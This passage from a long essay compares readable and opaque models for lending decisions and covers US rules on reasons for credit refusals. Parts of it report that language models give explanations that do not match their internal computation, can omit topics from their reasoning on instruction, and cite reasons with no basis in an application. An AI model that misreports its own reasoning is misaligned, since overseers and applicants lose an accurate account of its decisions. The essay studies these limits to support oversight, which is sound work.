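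Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, which is far longer than reasoning about a loan would usually be. AISI gave no figures on how often such omissions happen in ordinary use. A lender could tell a model never to mention postcodes, so an examiner needs to see the lender's instructions as well as the model's reasoning.

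OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that as basic training makes models better at predicting text, they can solve more without a chain of thought. Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, can give it more control over what its chain of thought contains, as can training on text written by other models. The researchers acknowledge that these two abilities are imperfect measures of how informative a chain of thought is, but they expect the text to become less useful for oversight as models improve. A bank that relies on chains of thought as evidence could therefore lose some of that evidence when it next upgrades its model.

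### Tracing one answer inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, gives a detailed example. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This second network breaks the calculations into features, patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9". For a single prompt, the researchers could map which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They then suppressed some features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the map predicted.

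When researchers asked a language model for the sum of 36 and 59, a map of its internal computation showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer and the other computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The answer was right, but the explanation did not match the calculation on the map. Tracing the computation can therefore show that a model's explanation of a single answer is false, which repeated runs cannot do.

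Anthropic said the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a researcher several hours. Those figures are from early 2025, and software can probably do more of the work now. But a loan file may run to thousands of words, and an outsider cannot trace anything without access to the network's internals. A court might order such an analysis in an important case, but a bank could hardly do one for every loan it refuses.

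### Letting a readable rule decide

A deployer can avoid much of this problem by not letting the language model decide. The model reads the documents and records facts, a fixed rule that people can read determines the decision, and the model puts the result into plain language. For Dana, the model would record the start date on her earliest payslip and quote the line it came from. The rule might require two years in the job. She could check the date against the payslip and apply the rule herself, without trusting the model's account of its own reasoning.

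The evidence for the last step is fairly good. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) had language models explain the decisions of separate fault detectors in industrial equipment. Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 followed the rules in the instructions, and reviewers rated 46 of a sample of 50 faithful. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the wrong cause, as the instructions required. A bank should want the same behaviour, because a letter that replaced the real reason with a better one would hide the error from Dana.

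In credit, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) likewise concludes that language models are best at putting checked reasons into words and should not replace the methods that find them. If boosted trees make the decision, however, a letter explaining it inherits the weaknesses of the feature attribution behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one such letter in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) from another model's output. The letter gives a 48-month repayment period as the main reason for refusing a loan and advises the applicant that a term closer to 18 months would be the most effective change. But 18 months is only the approximate average among approved applicants, so this person might still be refused at that term.

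Follow-up questions raise the same difficulty. In an invented dialogue in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), the system tells a refused applicant that a higher income would probably make the income factor less negative. The applicant still doesn't know whether the loan would be approved. The bank should have the language model send the changed figures to the scoring model, or to the fixed rule, and report the result.

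Gathering facts is the riskier step. A start date is easy to check, but if a rule depends on whether someone has "stable employment", the language model has to make the real judgement, and the influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found could affect it again. A European court might also treat that judgement as the decision itself, much as the CJEU did with SCHUFA's score. The bank should therefore limit the model to facts that it can quote from a document, let applicants correct them, and send unclear cases to a person.

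The main objection is that a fixed rule cannot take account of anything its writers did not foresee. Dana's letter about the merger would make no difference unless the rule allowed for a change in an employer's name or a member of staff could override it. A language model that weighed the whole file might treat her more fairly, and a doctor's case notes are even harder to reduce to a list of facts. For consumer credit, the readable rule still seems the better choice, because lenders already know most of the facts they need. The available tests also give little reason to prefer a language model's judgement of borrowers. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested how well three small models could tell borrowers who would repay from those who would not. They scored between 0.59 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Today's leading models may do much better, but a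 lender would have to show that they also predict repayment better than a rule its customers can read.

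## Does a model people can read have to be less accurate?

A lender that makes decisions with a readable rule may have to accept less accurate predictions. It can measure the loss in accuracy on a particular task, such as predicting which borrowers will default, by comparing the best interpretable model with the best model of any kind. The loss may be zero, because the best model of any kind might itself be interpretable. Comparing a neural network with a crude scorecard overstates the loss, since someone could have built a better scorecard.

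Studies of lending usually measure accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a lender can't use it to work out how many defaults to expect at its own cut-off.

### Rudin's argument

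The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case that models people can read are often no less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that anyone making decisions that seriously affect people should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

The argument starts from the premise that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are. This is a strong objection to approximations such as LIME, but a weaker one to counterfactuals, which can be exactly true.

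Most of the argument depends on Rudin's empirical claim that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as income or number of missed payments.

Rudin adds that readability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model notice mistakes in its data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed the results by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved its predictions far more by studying the results and reworking the data, and its most accurate final models were simple. However, a team could also use a readable model to clean its data and then train an opaque model on the cleaned data.

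Opaque models also lead to mistakes in use. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Staff also find it hard to combine an opaque score with facts the model didn't have. With a scorecard, the loan officer who saw Dana's payslips could have changed seven months to six years and added up the points again.

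Rudin concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists, and reports never having found a high-stakes task that needed an opaque model.

### Why a simple model might exist

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a good simple model before anyone has found it. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

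{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here F is the set of models being considered, L(f) is the error of model f on the data, L* is the lowest error of any model in F, and ε is the extra error the user will tolerate.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large Rashomon set (the models nearly as accurate as the best one) should include simple models. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, meaning that the two make similar predictions, then any ball of radius δ inside the set contains at least one simple model. So if four such balls fit in the set without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models.

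The set tends to be large when the data are noisy. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, show that noise increases the share of models that perform about equally well, partly because complicated models fit accidents in noisy data and analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler ones. Lending data are very noisy. Whether someone repays depends on illnesses, divorces and redundancies that happen after the loan, so no model can find them in an application form. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the effect may be weaker when there is little noise.

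The theory relies heavily on the assumption that a simple model lies close to every complicated one, which is close to the claim in dispute. It therefore gives a lender good reason to look for a simple model, but only a test on the lender's own data can show that there is one. If the Rashomon set is large, two equally accurate models may also refuse different people, and the lender has to justify choosing between them.

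### How scorecards and additive models work

Software can now design scorecards that look as if a person had written them. One of Rudin's examples estimates whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It has five lines, each worth one point. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, for instance, and being 40 or over subtracts one. The total, s, gives the risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 1))

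A total of 0 means a risk of 27%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73%. To build the card, the software searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise the prediction error plus a fixed penalty for every line. A higher penalty produces a shorter card, because the software keeps a line only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty.

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

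score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(utilisation) + …

The software learns one curve for each input, which anyone can view as a graph. To estimate a probability of default, the model adds the values from the curves and converts the total with the same kind of formula as the scorecard. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used version, builds each curve from boosted trees that use only that input, so thousands of trees add up to one graph per input. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that each input's contribution is easy to isolate because the model only adds the contributions together. If Ruth's lender used such a model, she could see from the income graph how a €3,000 raise would affect her result.

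The simplest additive model could not reproduce the scores from Ruth's lender, though, because 15 of the points she lost came from low income and high utilisation occurring together. A model that only added their separate effects would give her 55, enough for the loan, instead of 40. To capture the combined effect, analysts add a term for the pair, f₁₂(income, utilisation), which they can display as a grid of colours. The 15 points then appear in the grid, whereas the Shapley values had split them between the two inputs.

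### Results on tables

The broadest recent comparison that includes an additive model comes from Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 they judged realistic and sound, and tested 16 types of model. The additive model was an explainable boosting machine with pair terms. These are the AUCs of tuned models on four of the datasets:

| Task | Linear model | Additive model | Best boosted trees | Best neural network |
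|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default (30,000 customers) | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| German credit (1,000 applicants) | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Customers leaving a company (5,000) | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.921 | 0.932 |
| Airline passenger satisfaction (129,880) | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

On credit card default, the additive model achieved almost all of the boosted trees' improvement over the linear model. The German results varied by about 0.02 from one test to the next, so the differences in that row may be due to chance. The airline scores are close, but the additive model made nearly three times as many errors as the boosted trees, ranking 14 pairs of passengers in 1,000 wrongly compared with 5.

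The additive model did less well across all 51 datasets. Going by Erickson and colleagues' ratings, LightGBM, a popular kind of boosted trees, would beat it about 80% of the time, though often by very little. The additive model did badly on wind-tunnel measurements of the sound from aircraft wings, with a typical error of 1.96 decibels, compared with 1.15 for the best neural network. Such measurements contain little statistical noise, so this result fits the theory about Rashomon sets, but one dataset is weak support.

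Other studies of credit also find a small gap. In 2018 the scoring company FICO challenged researchers to build an opaque model of default and explain it. Rudin, whose team won a prize with an additive model instead, reports that interpretable and opaque models performed equally well. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used Lending Club loans and matched the performance of boosted trees with readable models that had only ten inputs. The researchers chose those inputs by running SHAP on an opaque model. This is a sensible use of both, since nobody has to rely on the SHAP values afterwards.

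*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a larger gap in a study of 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The study compared a neural network with a regularised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Regularisation keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit accidents in the data. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and the neural network had an AUC of 0.792. The neural network would therefore rank 58 more pairs in every 1,000 correctly, a substantial improvement.

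But this gap may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because the study compares the opaque models with a linear model and not with an additive one. On the credit card data in the table, the linear model trailed the boosted trees by 0.040, and the additive model trailed them by 0.002. An additive model might come as close for this lender, but the only way to know is to test one. Alcarva also found that the neural network treated a disadvantaged group worse than the logistic regression did. An adjustment largely corrected this but lowered the network's AUC to 0.765, which cut its lead over the logistic regression by about half.

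The best opaque models have improved since these comparisons. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A user supplies past cases with their outcomes, and the model predicts outcomes for new cases without separate training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's newest model leads the TabArena ranking, with a rating that implies it would beat the best boosted trees about 93% of the time. The published results leave out additive and linear models, which are presumably now further behind the best opaque models. But on credit card default, an earlier foundation model scored 0.788 in the 2025 tests, no better than the best ordinary neural network.

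TabArena also splits its data at random, whereas lenders use data on past applicants to make predictions about future ones. Prior Labs found that carefully tuned ordinary neural networks still did best on data split by date, although those datasets also tended to be larger. A lender should therefore test candidate models on applications from a later period than the training data.

### What a gap costs

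Suppose a lender makes 8,000 loans a year, and 400 borrowers (5.0%) default when it uses a readable model, compared with 376 (4.7%) when it uses an opaque one. If each default costs €5,000, the opaque model saves the lender €120,000 a year, or €15 per loan.

For this lender, €120,000 might pay for one or two analysts. The opaque model's extra testing, explanation software and disputes with customers such as Dana could easily use up that saving. For a bank with 800,000 loans, the same gap would be worth €12 million a year, while the cost of testing a model would not rise a hundredfold. Large lenders therefore have the strongest reason to prefer opaque models, but they can also best afford to look for a more accurate readable model.

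The lender might not notice the difference. With 8,000 loans, the number of defaults typically varies by about 27 from one year to the next by chance alone, which is more than the 24 the opaque model prevents. Testing both models on the same past borrowers would be more reliable than switching models and waiting a year.

### The asthma rule

In the best-known example of what a readable model can reveal, researchers in the United States in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

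Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home on a model's recommendation would have removed the care that kept them alive. The team decided not to use the neural network, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody knew about.

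Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with an additive model that included pair terms. It was about as accurate as the opaque models they tried. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time the pattern was visible in the asthma term, which doctors could remove or correct. Deleting asthma from the records before training would have worked less well, because the model could have recovered part of the pattern from related information.

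This mistake would have improved the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, because asthmatic patients in the test records also died less often, having received the same intensive care. The flaw would have shown up only after hospitals changed their treatment on the model's advice. The case therefore counts against some people's argument that proven accuracy is enough in medicine. It is weaker evidence for readable models in general, because someone still had to look at the asthma term and know enough medicine to find it suspicious. A pattern that seemed plausible could have gone unnoticed.

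### Images and free text

Rudin's claim about simple models depends on each column of the data having a meaning, which a single pixel in an image lacks. If a patient stands two centimetres to the left for an X-ray, nearly every pixel changes, so an additive model with a curve for each pixel would be inaccurate and uninformative. A neural network is more accurate because it learns its own intermediate features, such as edges and textures, but those features also make it hard to follow.

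Researchers have tried to make the last stage of such networks readable. Rudin describes a bird-identification network that learns typical parts from its training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares regions of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. The user sees the matching parts side by side, and the network uses those same comparisons in its calculation. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also reports no loss of accuracy from such designs.

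That is an achievement, but these networks are less fully readable than a scorecard. The user can see that the network judged two throats to be similar, but not whether it compared their colour, their shape or the lighting. A doctor would need to know which features were compared before trusting a match between two shadows on a lung. The design could still expose crude errors. Rudin mentions a network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from mobile machines. A radiologist would notice at once if a prototype consisted of that word.

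Free text causes similar difficulties. A model that gives points to individual words is easy to read, but it treats "missed no payments, lost no job" much like its opposite. Language models handle word order and context far better. The most practical readable design is again to extract facts from the text and pass them to a simple model. Rudin's work on the New York grid did this with repair reports, but it predates today's language models, so it doesn't show how large the accuracy gap is now.

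### Objections to readable models

A readable model can use a misleading input as easily as an opaque model can. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for building additive models from simple rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or faulty measurement and should not be mistaken for causes. In Alcarva's study, even the logistic regression, which was not given sensitive characteristics, disadvantaged one group. But people can see a readable model's inputs and challenge them, as the doctors did with asthma. This helps when the problem is one suspicious term, but less when it comes from many small terms that each look reasonable.

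A readable model can also become too large to read. With 24 inputs there are 276 possible pairs, each with its own grid. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and grids of standard additive models are often so jagged that experts cannot compare them with what they know. Koike restricts every pair term to a smooth hill or valley. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as standard ones with them. So making a readable model easier to read may reduce its accuracy, even where opaque models are no more accurate. An applicant has much less to read than an auditor, because she needs only one number from each graph, but she would still need help with 300 numbers.

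A more practical objection is that interpretable models can take more time and skill to build. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones designed to produce the simplest models took much longer to train. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, so a lender would have to try several. Rudin concedes that many organisations lack the necessary skills, but replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. This is convincing for credit, where a lender may use one model to decide thousands of applications.

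A company that sells scores has the most to lose from a readable model, because customers could copy it. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, but a company couldn't charge much for them. Rudin thinks only policy can solve this problem, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model.

Companies also worry that applicants will manipulate a score they understand. Rudin answers that the steps that improve a well-designed score should also make someone a better borrower, as paying off debt does. If a model marked people down for applying at 3 a.m., they could raise their score by applying at noon without becoming better borrowers, but a lender has little reason to want such an input.

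Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems the better start for lending, because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a figure for each lender. But a lender that wanted to keep its neural network could report the accuracy of a weak competitor, such as a barely tuned logistic regression. The rule would therefore have to require at least a well-tuned additive model, tested on the same later applicants as the network.

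## What must a lender tell someone it turns down?

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons, whether it uses a scorecard or an opaque model. Congress created this duty in 1976, when it extended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. Having to state its reasons makes it harder for a lender to hide an unlawful one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that this works only if the stated reasons are faithful. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of their race and give an innocuous reason.

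Congress also wanted the reasons to be useful. In a passage that the newsletter Fintech Takes quotes, legislators gave a recent change of employment as an example of a reason applicants should hear. They added that a lender may have acted on wrong information, which an applicant who was told the reason could correct.

### What the notice must contain

Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications* of Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice containing either its specific reasons or an offer to supply them. An applicant who gets only the offer has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

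The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered. A lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and must include every principal one, even if it will puzzle the applicant. The CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. If the lender automatically refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, it must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

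The commentary requires less detail. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A US lender could therefore give Dana the reason "length of employment" without mentioning the seven months. The statute and regulation also do not properly define a "principal reason", as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes.

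The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a lender relies on outside information, usually from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. Dana might find the false entry in that report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit checks. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so disclosing them does not satisfy ECOA. For example, missed payments might have lowered an applicant's score, while the lender refused the loan because it was too large for their income.

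### Reasons from a scorecard

The commentary describes two ways to choose reasons from a scorecard. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can be for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose Marcus, an American applicant, scores 170 points with a lender whose pass mark is 220.

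| Factor | Marcus | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 62 | 7 | 78 | 23 |
| Use of credit limits | 20 | 41 | 21 | 45 | 25 |
| Time in job | 10 | 28 | 18 | 30 | 20 |
| Recent credit applications | 15 | 24 | 9 | 27 | 12 |
| Time at address | 25 | 27 | 2 | 26 | 1 |
| Income | 45 | 40 | −5 | 60 | 15 |
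| Total | 170 | 222 | 52 | 266 | 96 |

Compared with people who just passed, Marcus falls furthest short on his use of credit limits, time in job, recent credit applications and payment history. If the lender compares him with all applicants instead, income replaces recent applications on the list. Both lists are lawful, even though his income is a strength in the first comparison.

Marcus can't tell from either list how close he came. If he matched the average of those who just passed on use of credit limits, time in job and recent applications, he would gain 48 points but still miss the pass mark by two, so he would also have to improve his payment history. The lender could work this out in seconds but has no duty to tell him.

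### What changes with boosted trees

Boosted trees have no points for income or time in job to subtract, because the effect of each input depends on the others. Lenders can use a feature attribution instead, and *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes Shapley values. These extend the older method. On a scorecard, where points add up, Shapley values calculated against the same comparison group are exactly the shortfalls in Marcus's table. With boosted trees, they also divide combined effects among the inputs, as in Ruth's case.

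The commentary accepts any method that gives results "substantially similar" to the two it describes. This similarity is easy to check for a scorecard, but boosted trees provide no list of shortfalls to compare the results with.

Lenders also have to reduce hundreds of inputs to a few phrases, known as reason codes. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy overview from a US non-profit research centre, gives an example of the detail this can lose. A model might treat late mortgage payments as a much worse sign when the borrower owes $200,000 than when they owe $50,000. The reason most faithful to the model would be the combination of late payments and a large balance, but a borrower who read that might pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

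Language models can give reasons that have no basis in the application. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested several on real mortgage applications, changing the neighbourhood from mostly White to mostly minority. One small model, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, often cited credit history although it had no credit information. Among Georgia applications it refused in both versions, it cited credit history for 52.6% when the neighbourhood was Black and 45.9% when it was White. A lender that passed on this reason would break the rule that reasons must describe factors it actually considered.

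### Tests on 3,000 refused applicants

FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University ran the most detailed public test of whether explanation tools can supply these reasons, with JPMorgan Chase among the funders. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) used credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The researchers built four models to predict default, including a logistic regression with 44 inputs, and boosted trees and a neural network with 652 each. They picked 3,000 applicants whose default risk the boosted trees put above 10%, and treated them as refused. Five software companies named the four inputs that counted most against each applicant, and the researchers did the same with free versions of SHAP and LIME.

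Since nobody knew the true reasons, the researchers tested the answers indirectly. They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse this lookalike too. They also improved the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell. These are the average results for the complex models:

| How the tool chose four inputs | Lookalikes the model accepted | Change in predicted risk after improvement | Applicants who then passed |
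|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

SHAP did this well only when the tool picked inputs that had raised the applicant's risk. Two other SHAP tools picked the largest values in either direction, so they could list one of the applicant's strengths as a reason for refusal. With one of these two tools, the model accepted 24% of the lookalikes. LIME did poorly mainly on the complex models. On the logistic regression, improving the inputs LIME chose lowered the risk by 12 points on average, compared with 7 points for the best group of SHAP tools.

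This is more encouraging than the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, where SHAP did little better than guessing. Those experiments did not include boosted trees, however. Still, the tests show only that the four inputs were relevant, and Blattner and colleagues accept that they cannot confirm these were the most important. Credit records contain many related entries, so someone who matches an applicant on four inputs will probably resemble them in many other ways.

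Good tools also gave different reasons for the same applicant. For the complex models, any two of the best SHAP tools had an average of 1.79 out of four inputs in common, compared with 2.38 for the logistic regression. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to closely related inputs, such as payments 30 days late and payments 60 days late. But sorting the inputs into 14 broader categories raised the average only to 2.25. The reasons an applicant receives could therefore still depend heavily on which company's software the lender bought.

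The study did not cover the final step, turning inputs into the phrases that applicants read, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide some inputs' names. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study on newer models. Sudjianto and Burakov have since tried another measure on real credit records. It compares the odds of default with and without knowledge of one part of an applicant's record, given the rest. This gives lenders another method but does not settle which method finds the principal reasons.

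### Advice on getting approved

Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies how each applicant could get approved within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. For the logistic regression, the tools suggested eight changes on average, and 80% of applicants would then have passed. For the boosted trees, they suggested 62 changes on average, and only 36% would have passed. With one tool, 98% of applicants would have passed the boosted trees, but only after 235 changes per person. Another tool kept to four changes, and 7% would have passed.

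About a quarter of the changes suggested for the boosted trees were outside the range seen in a year of real data. For 37% of applicants, the suggested changes included none of the four inputs the same company had named as reasons for the refusal. A lender that wants to give both reasons and advice therefore has to work them out separately.

The task may be easier for applicants who narrowly miss the cut-off. The sample included people whose predicted risk was so high that no realistic change could have got them approved within a year, and the researchers did not report separate results for those close to the cut-off.

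### The circulars and their withdrawal

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (June 2022), the CFPB confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for turning someone down, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It also told lenders to validate any method that only approximates their model, but did not say how accurate the method had to be.

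Circular 2023-03 dealt with the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms. Compliance Alliance, a service for banks, quotes the CFPB as saying that lenders could not rely on the checklist if its reasons did not specifically and accurately describe the lender's own reasons, and generally could not give broad or vague reasons that obscured the real ones.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The circulars only interpreted ECOA, which still requires reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate. A lender therefore still cannot comply if its model is too complex for it to identify its reasons. The withdrawal matters more for vague reasons. Since the commentary accepts "length of residence", a lender can now argue more confidently that "length of employment" is specific enough.

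Enforcement may matter more than either circular. *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices*, an article by the compliance software company Asurity, reports that in 2021 the CFPB sued a large online lender, alleging that nearly 72,000 notices gave inaccurate reasons. Applicants can also sue under ECOA, but they can seldom tell that a plausible reason is false. A regulator can check by comparing thousands of notices with the lender's model.

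### Why the 2026 rule matters for individual reasons

In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B but kept the duty to give reasons. The new rule, in force since 21 July, removes liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the lender intended. For example, a lender might give fewer points to people with little time in their job, which disadvantages women who have taken career breaks. Previously the lender would have had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need, and could still have lost if a less harmful practice would have met the same need.

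Under the new rule, a lender's use of a neutral factor breaches ECOA only if the lender intentionally used it as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, notes that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still impose liability for disparate impact.

Opponents have sued twice. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Washington in May, argues that the rule contradicts ECOA's wording and almost fifty years of regulation. It also points out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB considers its position the best reading of the statute, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Two of the plaintiffs sell fair-lending analysis and say they have lost work because of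 the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought the second case on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the litigation as ongoing.

The notice has the same content as before but is less useful to an applicant who claims discrimination. A woman refused for "length of employment" could previously have used the notice to identify a factor that disproportionately excludes women. Under the new rule, she needs evidence that the lender intended to exclude women, which feature attribution cannot provide. An accurate notice might even help the lender by showing that it relied on a neutral factor.

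Lenders also have less reason to examine their models for effects that no single notice reveals. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, needed data on about 80,000 personal loans to audit one online lending platform. Before the rule changed, CFPB examiners found that some credit card lenders' scoring models contributed to racial disparities and, according to LexBlog, directed those lenders to search for less discriminatory models. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) documents how lenders developed such testing programmes under fair lending law.

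In FinRegLab's tests, removing the inputs that seemed to cause the disparities made the models less accurate and barely fairer, while automated searches through many alternative models worked better. Explaining the disparities may therefore not be the best way to reduce them, and a lender could send accurate notices for years without looking for a fairer model.

### The dispute over fuller reasons

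Consumer groups want more helpful notices. FinRegLab describes proposals to make lenders explain how each factor counted against the applicant, or give individual advice on getting approved. Lenders object that applicants would game the system, that competitors would learn trade secrets, and that stricter rules would discourage the use of complex models that could widen access to credit.

The case for saying how each factor counted is strong, because a lender that knows Marcus lost points for his time in the job can easily add that the time was too short. Individual advice is harder to give, as the 62 suggested changes show, but a lender could run its model on a few realistic changes and tell the applicant whether any would be enough for approval.

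The risk of gaming depends on what the lender discloses. Blattner and colleagues discuss the example of someone who learns that card debt counts against them and moves it to a personal loan. The move may help them little if the model also takes the new loan into account. The models in that study used credit bureau data, which applicants cannot simply misstate. Lenders have more reason to worry about facts that applicants report themselves, especially if a notice reveals the exact threshold.

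Trade secrets are a better argument against disclosing an applicant's points than against giving clearer reasons. If every notice showed all the applicant's points, a competitor could rebuild Marcus's scorecard from a modest number of notices. A notice that gives four reasons drawn from 652 inputs reveals far less. Yet FinRegLab reports that lenders use broad reason codes partly because they worry about revealing proprietary information, even though the regulation does not require codes that broad.

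The argument about access is the most serious because it concerns people who might otherwise get no loan. FinRegLab expects more accurate models, particularly those using new kinds of data, to help millions of people whom traditional models cannot easily assess, including disproportionate numbers of Black, Hispanic and lower-income consumers. In the Stanford tests, the boosted trees had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.820 for the logistic regression. That difference is substantial, but lenders may not need an opaque model to achieve some of it. The companies built six models, one of which had only 20 inputs and was meant to be easier to interpret. The least accurate of the six had an AUC of 0.844, so the 20-input model closed at least 47% of the gap between the logistic regression and the boosted trees.

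To support the claim about access, lenders would have to count how many more people they could approve at the same default rate, which a higher AUC does not show. The duty to give reasons allows complex models but requires lenders to choose and test their explanation tools carefully, which the FinRegLab results suggest they should do anyway.

The lender could avoid most of these objections by printing, next to each reason, the value it had on file, such as "time in current job: seven months". This would reveal no weights or thresholds and give applicants little help in gaming the system. Dana would have seen the mistake immediately, though the approach would work less well for inputs that combine many entries.

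## Do doctors and patients need to know why a system gives its advice?

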